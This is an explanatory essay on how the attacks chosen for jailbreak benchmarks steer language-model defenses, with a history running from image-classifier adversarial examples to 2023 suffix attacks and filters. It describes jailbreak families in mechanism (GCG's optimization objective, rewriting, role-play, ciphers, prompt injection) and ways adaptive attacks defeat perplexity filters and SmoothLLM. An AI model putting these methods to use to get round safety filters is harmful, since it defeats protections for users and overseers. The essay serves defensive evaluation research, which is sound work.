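# How the attacks chosen for red-teaming benchmarks shape the defenses built for language models

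## What a red-teaming benchmark contains and how it could steer defenses

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find inputs that make it do what its developers trained it not to do. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and many add a guardrail, a separate filter that screens the model's inputs or outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a user the refused content anyway. Researchers have published dozens of ways to write jailbreaks, along with many defenses against them. They compare these attacks and defenses using benchmarks, which are shared collections of harmful requests and attacks, run under fixed rules, that give each model or defense a score.

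The attacks that designers choose for a red-teaming benchmark affect a defense's score, and they may also affect what people build. A team that tests its defense on a benchmark will notice the attacks in it and may never notice others. If many teams do this, models could end up well protected against the attacks that designers chose and poorly protected against the rest. This is usually called benchmark overfitting, which means improvement on a benchmark's attacks that does not carry over to other attacks.

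### The parts of a benchmark

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is small enough to describe part by part. It has 100 target behaviors, the harmful things an attacker wants from the model, such as writing a phishing email. They fall into ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Each behavior has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, because a defense that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect. The benchmark started with four attacks and includes the prompts that each one produced. It tests two models with downloadable weights (Vicuna and Llama-2) and two that users reach only through a company's servers (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), either alone or combined with one of five defenses. A judge, here another language model, decides from each response whether the attack worked, and the score is the share of attacks that succeeded.

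The choice of judge matters a good deal. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. An older method that searches the response for set phrases agreed with the experts 56 percent of the time and counted 64 percent of the harmless responses as successful attacks. Llama-3-70B, the language model they chose, agreed with the experts about 91 percent of the time.

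Benchmark designers sort their material in two ways that are easy to confuse. A taxonomy of harms sorts requests by what the attacker asks for, such as weapons, fraud or hate speech, while a taxonomy of attacks sorts them by how the attacker asks, such as in a cipher or inside a story. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call the two schemes complementary and orthogonal, since one attack can carry requests for any of the harms. A benchmark can therefore cover many harms but few types of attack, and its size is a poor guide to how many types it covers. In a comparison in *JailBound* (2026), SafetyBench has 11,435 test items and no attack types, while HarmBench has 510 items and 18 attack types.

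### The main families of attack

An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism. Six families come up again and again.

In suffix optimization, a search procedure finds a string, often unreadable, that the attacker appends to the request. The best-known procedure is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, which uses the model's gradients (a measure of how each change to the input would change the output) to pick better strings. GCG takes a lot of computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports 500 steps of 512 queries each for a suffix of only 20 tokens, the word fragments that models read.

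In a rewriting attack, a second language model rephrases the request, looks at the target's answer and tries again. The version in JailbreakBench, PAIR, needed an average of 34 queries against Vicuna, while GCG needed about 256,000.

Role-play and template attacks are the oldest kind. The attacker writes a prompt that can hold any request, often one that gives the model a persona with no scruples. Encoding attacks put the request into a cipher, a format such as Base64, or a rarely used language, so that the model can still understand it but its safety training or guardrail fails to catch it. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation in which each message looks acceptable.

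Prompt injection instead targets the model's user. The attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. The danger is greatest with agents, which are models that can use tools to send messages or change files.

Some attacks belong to more than one family. One of the four attacks in JailbreakBench, for example, combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) handles this overlap by sorting each attack twice, once by how it searches for a prompt and once by how it packages the request. No list of families can be complete, so every benchmark covers only a selection of possible attacks. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that any input could be an attack on a language model and that researchers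 have no agreed way to bound the possibilities.

### The score is a weighted average

Suppose a suite holds N attack prompts. For each prompt xᵢ the model gives a response f(xᵢ), and the judge J returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (1/N) × Σᵢ J(f(xᵢ))

Now sort the prompts by family. If family k supplies nₖ of the N prompts and has a success rate of its own, ASRₖ, the same sum becomes

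ASR = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × ASRₖ

The overall score is the mean of the family scores, weighted by each family's share of the list. Adding another suffix attack to a suite therefore raises the weight of suffixes, even if nobody chose that weight deliberately.

Chao and colleagues' results for three defenses on Vicuna show how much the choice of attacks can matter. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, which catches gibberish. SmoothLLM runs several randomly altered copies of the prompt. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and has a safety classifier inspect what is left. Chao and colleagues report each attack separately; the last column here averages the four with equal weights.

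| Vicuna with | GCG suffix | PAIR rewriting | Template | Template plus random search | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 80% | 69% | 90% | 89% | 82% |
| Perplexity filter | 3% | 69% | 90% | 88% | 62.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 55% | 73% | 68% | 50% |
| Erase-and-Check | 17% | 0% | 1% | 24% | 10.5% |

The perplexity filter is the best of the three defenses against GCG alone, but the worst on the equal-weight mean of all four attacks. Without GCG in the suite, it lowers the mean only from 82.7 to 82.3 percent. The filter overtakes Erase-and-Check only when GCG makes up more than about 84 percent of the suite and the other three attacks share the rest equally. A paper that tests only suffixes is above that threshold, with a share of 100 percent.

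Published attack lists differ widely in how many ciphers they include. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) ranked models by their average attack success rate over a list in which seven of the sixteen text attacks search for suffixes and none uses a cipher. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers. A defense that stopped only ciphers would look effective on the second list and useless on the first.

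An average also hides the worst case, which an attacker is free to choose. Against Llama-2 without any defense, PAIR succeeded 0 percent of the time, GCG 3 percent, the template 0 percent and the random-search attack 90 percent. The mean is 23 percent. Without the random-search attack, it would be 1 percent, and the model would appear to resist nearly every attempt.

An ASR also depends on more than the list of attacks. *JailBound* reports average rates for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that range from 22 percent on one benchmark to 67 percent on another, and those benchmarks differ in their requests as well as their attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the ASR as an estimate whose meaning depends on the attacker's assumed goals and resources, the judge, and how many tries count as one attempt. It analyzes a published comparison in which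 one attack scored 89 percent and GCG scored 31 percent. The first attack's score counted the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG's counted only one response. If a request has a 1 percent chance of working on each try, its chance of working at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

Judge errors do similar damage. If a judge catches a share TPR of the true successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures, a true success rate α will on average show up as

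TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each have a true attack success rate of 50 percent and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, one scores 60 percent and the other 46. The same can happen between attack families. Unreadable suffixes may produce rambling answers that a judge misclassifies as compliance, so judge error could account for part of the gap between families. Comparisons within one table, with one judge and equal numbers of tries, are safer than comparisons across papers, but judge error can still distort them.

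### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to know, to have access to and to be able to spend. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which GCG needs. A black-box attacker with scores sends prompts and sees the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs. A black-box attacker without scores sees only the text, as an ordinary user does. (A suffix found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one, so white-box methods can reach models whose weights are secret.)

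An attack can be static or adaptive, whatever access the attacker has. A static attack reuses a fixed set of prompts against every defense. For an adaptive attack, someone studies a particular defense and designs or optimizes the attack against it. The figures in the table above come from static attacks. Chao and colleagues found prompts that worked on the undefended model and replayed them against each defense. They note that this gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

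Static testing is nevertheless common. Nasr and colleagues report that papers on defenses often reuse old jailbreak prompts, or run general attacks such as GCG with small compute budgets and without adapting them to the defense. Fixed sets of attacks are easy to run and make results comparable, which is the main purpose of a benchmark, but they suit some defenses better than others. Mazeika and colleagues left external filters out of their large comparison because testing a filter fairly requires attacks designed for it.

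### Three routes from a list of attacks to a defense

A benchmark can steer defenses most directly by serving as training data. Chao and colleagues offer their stored prompts as a starting set for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to refuse them. The benchmark's attack families then shape the resulting defense. *DoubtProbe* (2026) raises the same problem for guardrails, since a classifier fitted to a curated set of attacks can do well on similar attacks while overfitting to their particular features. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack set partly because developers can train on open prompts and raise their models' scores without making the models more robust.

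A benchmark can also determine which numbers a paper has to report. Most of the evidence for this comes from machine learning in general. In the interviews for *More than Marketing?* (2024), people who used benchmarks for research counted a better score as success in itself, while those who used them for products wanted further testing. A researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) said that when people write a typical paper, "their immediate goal has to be to get another 2%". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that when prestige depends on top scores, small improvements to proven methods become the safest choice. According to work reviewed in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), when one benchmark dominates a field, methods that already fit its quirks have an advantage.

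Jailbreak research shows signs of such habits too. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) still uses 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection published in 2023, for most of its experiments. This shows that a list of requests has stayed in use, but the general studies cannot establish whether lists of attacks persist in the same way.

The last way a benchmark can steer defenses is through the effort needed to add new attacks. Fang and colleagues write that engineers adding an attack to an existing suite by hand have to read the paper, fit the method to the suite's code and check that it reproduces the published results, often weeks or months after publication. Running an attack already in the suite takes a few lines of code, so a team with a deadline will choose from those. Automation may be weakening this effect, since Fang and colleagues' system turns a paper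 into a working attack in 28 minutes on average. But for their 30 reproductions they accepted only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, so the older benchmarks still influenced which attacks were added.

### Three claims and a rival explanation

The worry about benchmarks combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One hypothesis is that defenses match the attack families that benchmarks contain. Testing it requires counting the families that benchmarks include and those that the defenses' designers had in mind or trained on. Some overlap is certain, because benchmark and defense designers read the same papers. A family that real attackers use heavily but that both benchmarks and defenses neglect would be stronger evidence.

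Another is that defenses fail outside those families. Testing this requires a family of attacks that the designers used only to test the defense, not to design or train it, with success rates measured with and without the defense. In one small example, the template worked on Vicuna 90 percent of the time with or without the perplexity filter. Failure under an adaptive attack is weaker evidence, because an attacker who beats a suffix filter with a better suffix shows that the filter is weak but is still using the same family of attack. If a test changes both the family and the attacker's effort, its results can't establish which change broke the defense.

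The remaining claim, that benchmarks cause defenses to work on the attacks they test and fail on others, is the hardest to establish. Defenses could show the same pattern for other reasons. Good evidence would be defenders changing what they work on after a benchmark adds or drops a family of attacks, or defenses developed on different benchmarks failing on different attacks. Statements by defense designers about why they chose their targets would also help.

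The main rival explanation is that benchmark designers and defense developers both focus on attacks that are easy to automate. Nasr and colleagues write that researchers came to language models from work on image classifiers, where automated search had beaten any human attacker with little computation, and tried to repeat that success. Rando and colleagues observe that personas, long conversations and social engineering exploit qualities that are hard to optimize automatically. HarmBench's designers also left out some attacks because they cost too much to run or had no complete public code. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) similarly suggests that designers drift toward the most visible kinds of attack.

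The rival explanation, ease of automation, is hard to separate from the possibility that benchmarks steer defenses by making attacks easier to run, because in both cases defenders work on whatever is easy to run. The explanations differ in when the attack became easy. If defenders were already working on a family before any benchmark included it, the benchmark did not start that work, though it may have prolonged it. If a family was awkward to test until a benchmark packaged it, and defenses followed, the benchmark is more likely to be the cause. The explanations also predict different results from adding the names and prompts of neglected families to a benchmark. Defenders should turn to those families if benchmarks steer defenses, but if ease of automation matters more, little will change until someone finds an easy way to generate new attacks of the same kind.

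## 2014 to 2022: image classifiers and the small-perturbation benchmark

Before they turned to language models, researchers spent most of a decade defending image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "stop sign". Nearly all of this work used one narrow definition of an attack, which grew out of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The paper reported that a change too small for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Other networks often mislabeled the altered picture too, even when they were trained on different images. Researchers have called such inputs adversarial examples ever since.

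### A definition that made testing easy

The attacker starts with an image x whose correct label is y, and adds a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the pixel values. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ any label other than y, provided that δ is small. "Small" means that δ lies inside an Lp-norm ball:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The norm on the left measures the size of the change, and ε is the limit. The most common version, L∞, measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the usual limit is 8/255, about 3 percent of the range from darkest to brightest. The L2 version limits the ordinary geometric length of δ, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

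This definition saved researchers from checking each altered image, because a change this small should not alter what the picture shows and the original label stays correct. The score, robust accuracy, is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under every permitted change. The search for a harmful change is also easy to automate. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves each pixel in the direction that raises the classifier's error, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had introduced a fast method for generating adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, reports that the three meant the Lp problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped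 that a solution would carry over to other problems.

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If PGD fails on an image, a better search might still succeed, and computing the exact figure is intractable for networks of realistic size. A defense can therefore score well either because it is robust or because the search was poor.

### Training on the attack

Ordinary training chooses a network's weights θ to make its average loss ℓ, a measure of its errors, as small as possible. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), adds an attacker to the problem:

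min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

First, the inner part uses PGD to search for the permitted change to each training image that most increases the network's loss. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed image correctly, and the cycle repeats with new attacks on the updated network.

The maximum covers only changes inside the ball, so nothing in the formula penalizes errors on a rotated or foggy picture. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) describes this situation with two sets of attacks, a source set S that the designer trains on and a larger target set T that contains S. The worst loss over T can't be lower than the worst loss over S, because every attack in S is also in T. Training directly lowers the loss over S, but experiments have to determine whether the loss over T also falls.

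Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran such an experiment in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack at various strengths, using 100 categories from the ImageNet photo collection. They tested models trained on L∞ or L2 against six other distortions: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, and computer-optimized fog, snow and patterned noise. A score near 100 means a model does about as well against an attack as models trained against it.

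| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ | Mean score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training partly carried over to unforeseen attacks. Even the heaviest L∞ training more than doubled the score on them, and up to ε = 4 that score rose along with the L∞ score. Beyond that, the L∞ score kept rising for a while as the score on unforeseen attacks fell, which is measurable overfitting to the benchmark. A developer who chose a model by its L∞ score would pick the one trained at ε = 16, although the L2-trained model scores 13 points higher on unforeseen attacks. Joint training on L∞ and L2 took twice the computation of L2 training alone and raised the best mean score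 only from 50.7 to 50.9.

Gilmer and colleagues tried cruder attacks on Madry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken with perturbations within ε, the limit it was built for. When they altered only the background and left the digit legible, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of its internals. Both attacks go far beyond ε, so neither refutes the original claim.

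### Defenses that hid the gradient

Many other defenses interfered with the attacker's search. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference that were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that are useless to attacks such as PGD, which uses the gradient to determine how to change each pixel. The classifier could still be fooled, but PGD could no longer find the images that would fool it. Some of these defenses included a step such as rounding, which has no usable derivative. Others added randomness, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

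Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. If a defense rounded its input, they ran it unchanged but calculated the gradient as if the rounding were a smooth function. They averaged the gradient over many random draws to handle randomness, and rewrote the problem in variables that avoided the loop to handle long chains of computation. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially, always within the limits that the defense's designers had set. They could not reduce the claimed robustness of two other defenses, both of which were forms of adversarial training.

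Testing then appeared to improve. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen of the published defenses they selected, although most had come with adaptive tests of their own. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how many defenses fail in general.

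The table below shows some results from both studies. The data and limits differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Defense | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Retested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pixel encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
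| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Several models trained to disagree | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Several models joined by an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained detectors, one per category | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Few of these attacks needed new ideas. For the models trained to disagree, tripling PGD's step size was enough to cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. Running it for 250 steps cut accuracy to 10 percent, and repeated runs plus a second kind of attack lowered it further. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. The pixel encoding is a worse case, because combining it with adversarial training gave lower accuracy under attack than the 47 percent that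 Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the combined defense against a weak attack, so it had no protection from a stronger one.

All of these failures happened inside the Lp ball, so we can learn little from them about unfamiliar families of attack. The designers had matched their defenses too closely to a search procedure. The defenses stopped PGD as people usually ran it but failed against better searches through the same set of images.

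### What AutoAttack and RobustBench standardized

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to automate as much of a good test as they could. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with no settings for the user to get wrong, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls. A third searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. They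 offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, with fixed datasets and a fixed ε for each. It grew to more than 120 evaluations. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimization loop on each input, because no standard attack tests them reliably, and they acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard. They also made AutoAttack issue a warning whenever Square Attack finds noticeably more errors than the gradient-based attacks, which is a sign of a hidden gradient. One model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4 percent scored 18.5 percent under AutoAttack and 7.4 percent after 30 restarts of Square Attack.

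RobustBench deliberately tests models on the kind of perturbation they trained on. Croce and colleagues list it as a shortcoming of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, that it judged defenses under threat models different from those used in training. This is fair if the aim is to check a paper's claim, since a defense that promises L∞ robustness has not promised anything about fog. But it also means that a model's rank for L∞ doesn't depend on how it handles unforeseen attacks. (A separate leaderboard covers everyday corruptions such as blur, with no attacker involved.)

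Croce and colleagues started RobustBench with L∞ and L2 because those were already the most studied, and two years earlier Gilmer and colleagues had counted well over fifty papers that followed the same rules. The leaderboard therefore can't have created that focus. The focus came from a shared definition that Goodfellow and colleagues had chosen because it was easy to evaluate, which favors the rival explanation, ease of automation. RobustBench may have helped prolong the focus, however. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

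### Checkable progress on a doubtful target

The fixed definition made it possible to show that a claim of robustness was wrong. Athalye and colleagues could refute a claim because it specified ε, and the defense's designer could not reply that the attacker had cheated. The same limit lets researchers track progress over years. At about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model that survived in 2018 had a robust accuracy of 47 percent, while the leader on RobustBench in 2021 reached 66.6 percent, with extra training data and under a generally tougher test. The leading entries were still variants of adversarial training, so the field had at least established which idea worked. Models on the leaderboard with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on blurred or otherwise corrupted images. Robust models are less accurate than standard ones on ordinary images, and *VanillaBench*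 finds that this gap has narrowed but remains substantial.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that clear rules made follow-up work easier, but they object that the rules describe hardly any real attacker. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would need a change that people could not detect, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can visibly crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so there is no original for the image to resemble.

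Gilmer and colleagues add that an attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, which makes this attack easier. Goodfellow disagrees with his coauthors about how much the number of errors matters, and argues in the same paper that security depends more on whether attackers can find errors easily and repeat them. Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting from observed attacks, and praise an earlier spam filter built to catch deliberately misspelled words.

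Croce and colleagues concede much of the objection when they call Lp robustness necessary but not sufficient and say that a good score does not guarantee safety in use. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the Lp definition was a reasonable starting point but a poor thing to keep maximizing, because moderate L∞ training helped against unforeseen attacks and heavier training undid part of that gain.

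### What carries over to language models

The lesson about testing applies almost unchanged to language models. A defense can again stop the usual search without removing the weakness, for instance by making gradients uninformative to GCG. Nasr and colleagues repeated Tramèr and colleagues' exercise in 2025 when they retested twelve language-model defenses. Adversarial training also has the same limit, because developers who train a model on one kind of jailbreak are still minimizing the maximum loss over a restricted set of attacks. HarmBench's designers left filters out of their large comparison for much the same reason that RobustBench excludes randomized classifiers.

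Text has no equivalent of the ε-ball. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating the sentence changes every word but keeps the meaning. Since no distance limit defines which inputs a model should treat alike, designers of jailbreak benchmarks have to list attacks instead. An L∞ score covers every change up to the limit, if the search is good enough, whereas a jailbreak score covers only the prompts on the list. The choice of attacks therefore matters more for language models than it did for classifiers. Automated search is also harder because text is made of discrete tokens, which an attacker can't change by 3 percent as they could a pixel value. Scoring requires a judge because there is no fixed label to compare with.

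Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about realism applies differently to language models. Real people write jailbreaks, and jailbreaks fit a category in that paper's taxonomy, inputs that may take any form as long as they carry some required content. Jailbreaks as a whole are therefore a much more realistic threat than invisible changes to a photograph. The doubt applies to particular families of jailbreak, such as optimized suffixes, which are the closest thing in text to pixel perturbations and take far more computation than rewording a request by hand.

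## 2023: suffix attacks and the filters built to catch them

Before the summer of 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to generate them automatically had little success. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then introduced GCG, which could generate as many jailbreaks as an attacker's computing power allowed. Within three months, four papers proposed or tested defenses against it. These defenses relied mainly on three weaknesses of GCG's suffixes: they are improbable as text, they stop working after small edits, and their length is limited.

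### What GCG optimizes

A chatbot that begins an answer by agreeing to help will usually go on to help. GCG therefore does not search for a harmful answer directly. It looks for a suffix s that makes an agreeable opening as likely as possible, by minimizing

loss(s) = −log p(t | r, s)

Here r is the request, and t is an opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Without the restatement, the search could succeed with a suffix that only changes the subject to something harmless.

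At each step, GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacements for every token in the suffix, measures the loss for a random batch of them and keeps the best. AutoPrompt, the older method it builds on, considered only one position per step. Considering every position is a small change, but it raised the success rate from 25 percent to 88 percent when the task was to make Vicuna output an exact harmful sentence.

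The loss doesn't reward readable text, so a typical suffix is a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code. The same suffix often works for many requests. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests to Llama-2, and it worked on 84 of 100 new ones. They also tried suffixes optimized on open models against closed models, using several per request and counting a success if any of them worked. The success rate was 87 percent on GPT-3.5, 47 percent on GPT-4 and 2 percent on Claude 2.

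They also found that rewording a prompt by hand could often make a failed attack work. One of them spent at most 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each request that had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all the requests then worked.

### How AdvBench became the default test

Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench to test GCG. It has 500 harmful sentences for a model to reproduce exactly and about 500 harmful behaviors, phrased as instructions. The behaviors are the part that other researchers adopted. All four defense papers from 2023 used them, as did many later ones. JailbreakBench took 18 of its 100 behaviors from AdvBench.

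AdvBench lists requests but contains no attacks, so it doesn't favor suffixes by itself. But it was released with working code for GCG, so anyone who downloaded both had requests, an attack and a way of scoring, which in practice made a benchmark with one attack family.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench came out in 2024, too late to have steered these first defenses toward suffixes. One of the four papers, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), explains why it chose suffixes. It describes optimized attacks as "particularly problematic because their discovery can be automated" and because they easily bypass safeguards built from hand-written data. This fits the rival explanation, that suffixes were chosen because they are easy to automate. It is also a sensible security argument, since an attacker who has a program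 doesn't need skill or patience.

### The perplexity filter

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. For a text x of t tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric average probability of one in a thousand. Ordinary English has a far lower perplexity. A perplexity filter computes the perplexity of each prompt and rejects those above a threshold.

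Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so all of these harmful requests pass the filter by design, and the model has to refuse them unaided. They tested the filter on GCG prompts for five models, and at most 1 percent got through. They also tried a windowed version, which checks the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and rejects it if any chunk is too improbable. No GCG prompts passed this version.

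The filter also rejected between 6 and 9 percent of ordinary instructions, depending on the version, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter used alone. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) studied this problem using about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90 percent of its GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but so did some harmless prompts, especially short phrases, code, mathematics and text in other languages. Because many of the harmless prompts were short and prompts with a suffix are long, Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 working suffix prompts in the test set.

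Alon and Kamfonas's perplexity filter caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in their test set. These had about the same perplexity as normal text, and Alon and Kamfonas state that their method does not work on them. This was the first published test of a perplexity filter on anything other than suffix attacks.

To simulate an attacker who knows about the filter, Jain and colleagues also added perplexity to GCG's loss, so that the search would prefer fluent suffixes. With a small weight on fluency, the suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20 percent passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. This surprised them, because attacks on image classifiers usually achieve such a combined goal easily. They attributed the result to the weakness of search methods for text and warned that these methods could improve quickly.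 *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) already cited two new attacks, both named AutoDAN, that got past perplexity filters with natural-looking text.

### SmoothLLM

Jain and colleagues had also used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the model. This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79 to 5 percent, the same as for requests with no suffix. A suffix seems to depend on its exact wording, which paraphrasing destroys.

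*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that much smaller changes are enough to stop the attack. GCG's suffixes worked on Vicuna 98 percent of the time. Replacing a random 10 percent of the characters in each suffix reduced that rate to below 1 percent.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt and replaces a random q percent of the characters in each. It changes characters throughout the prompt because it cannot detect where a suffix begins. The model answers every copy, and a judge classifies each answer as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers from the majority class.

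Robey and colleagues back this up with a guarantee, which rests on an assumption that they call k-instability: a suffix fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. Their average attack on Llama-2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With q at 10 percent, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters, and on average about nine of those fall in the suffix. If k is 5, most copies will be harmless. Let p be the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The chance that the vote comes out safe is then

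Σ from j = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of N. With ten copies and p = 0.8, this comes to 99.4 percent. With p = 0.3 it is only 15 percent, which is worse than using a single copy. Voting strengthens whichever outcome is already more common. It helps against a suffix that breaks easily, but it hurts against a role-play prompt that the model can still read despite the typing errors.

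The voting rule also means that SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer when most of its answers are harmful, even though its judge has just labeled that answer a jailbreak. A system that refused whenever the judge found any harmful answer would be safer, though it would also refuse more harmless requests.

Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM for suffix attacks but also tested it on PAIR, where it halved the attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. They also optimized an adaptive version of GCG against a simplified copy of the defense, but it did no better than ordinary GCG. SmoothLLM requires extra computation, since the model has to answer N prompts instead of one, and it causes some loss of quality. With 20 copies and 5 percent of the characters changed, Vicuna's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4 to 71.9 percent.

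### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues wanted a defense that would hold against attacks nobody had invented yet. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, erase-and-check labels the prompt harmful.

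Suppose an attacker adds a suffix α of at most d tokens to a harmful request P. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P. If the filter flags P on its own, erase-and-check must flag P + α, whatever α says and however the attacker found it. Averaged over a set of requests, this gives Kumar and colleagues' safety certificate:

E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[filter(P)] for every α of at most d tokens

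The certificate is a proof, and it covers even suffixes that look like perfect English. But it doesn't apply if the attacker rewords P, uses a longer suffix or encodes the request in a cipher. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to P for future work. The certificate also doesn't cover requests that the filter misses even without a suffix.

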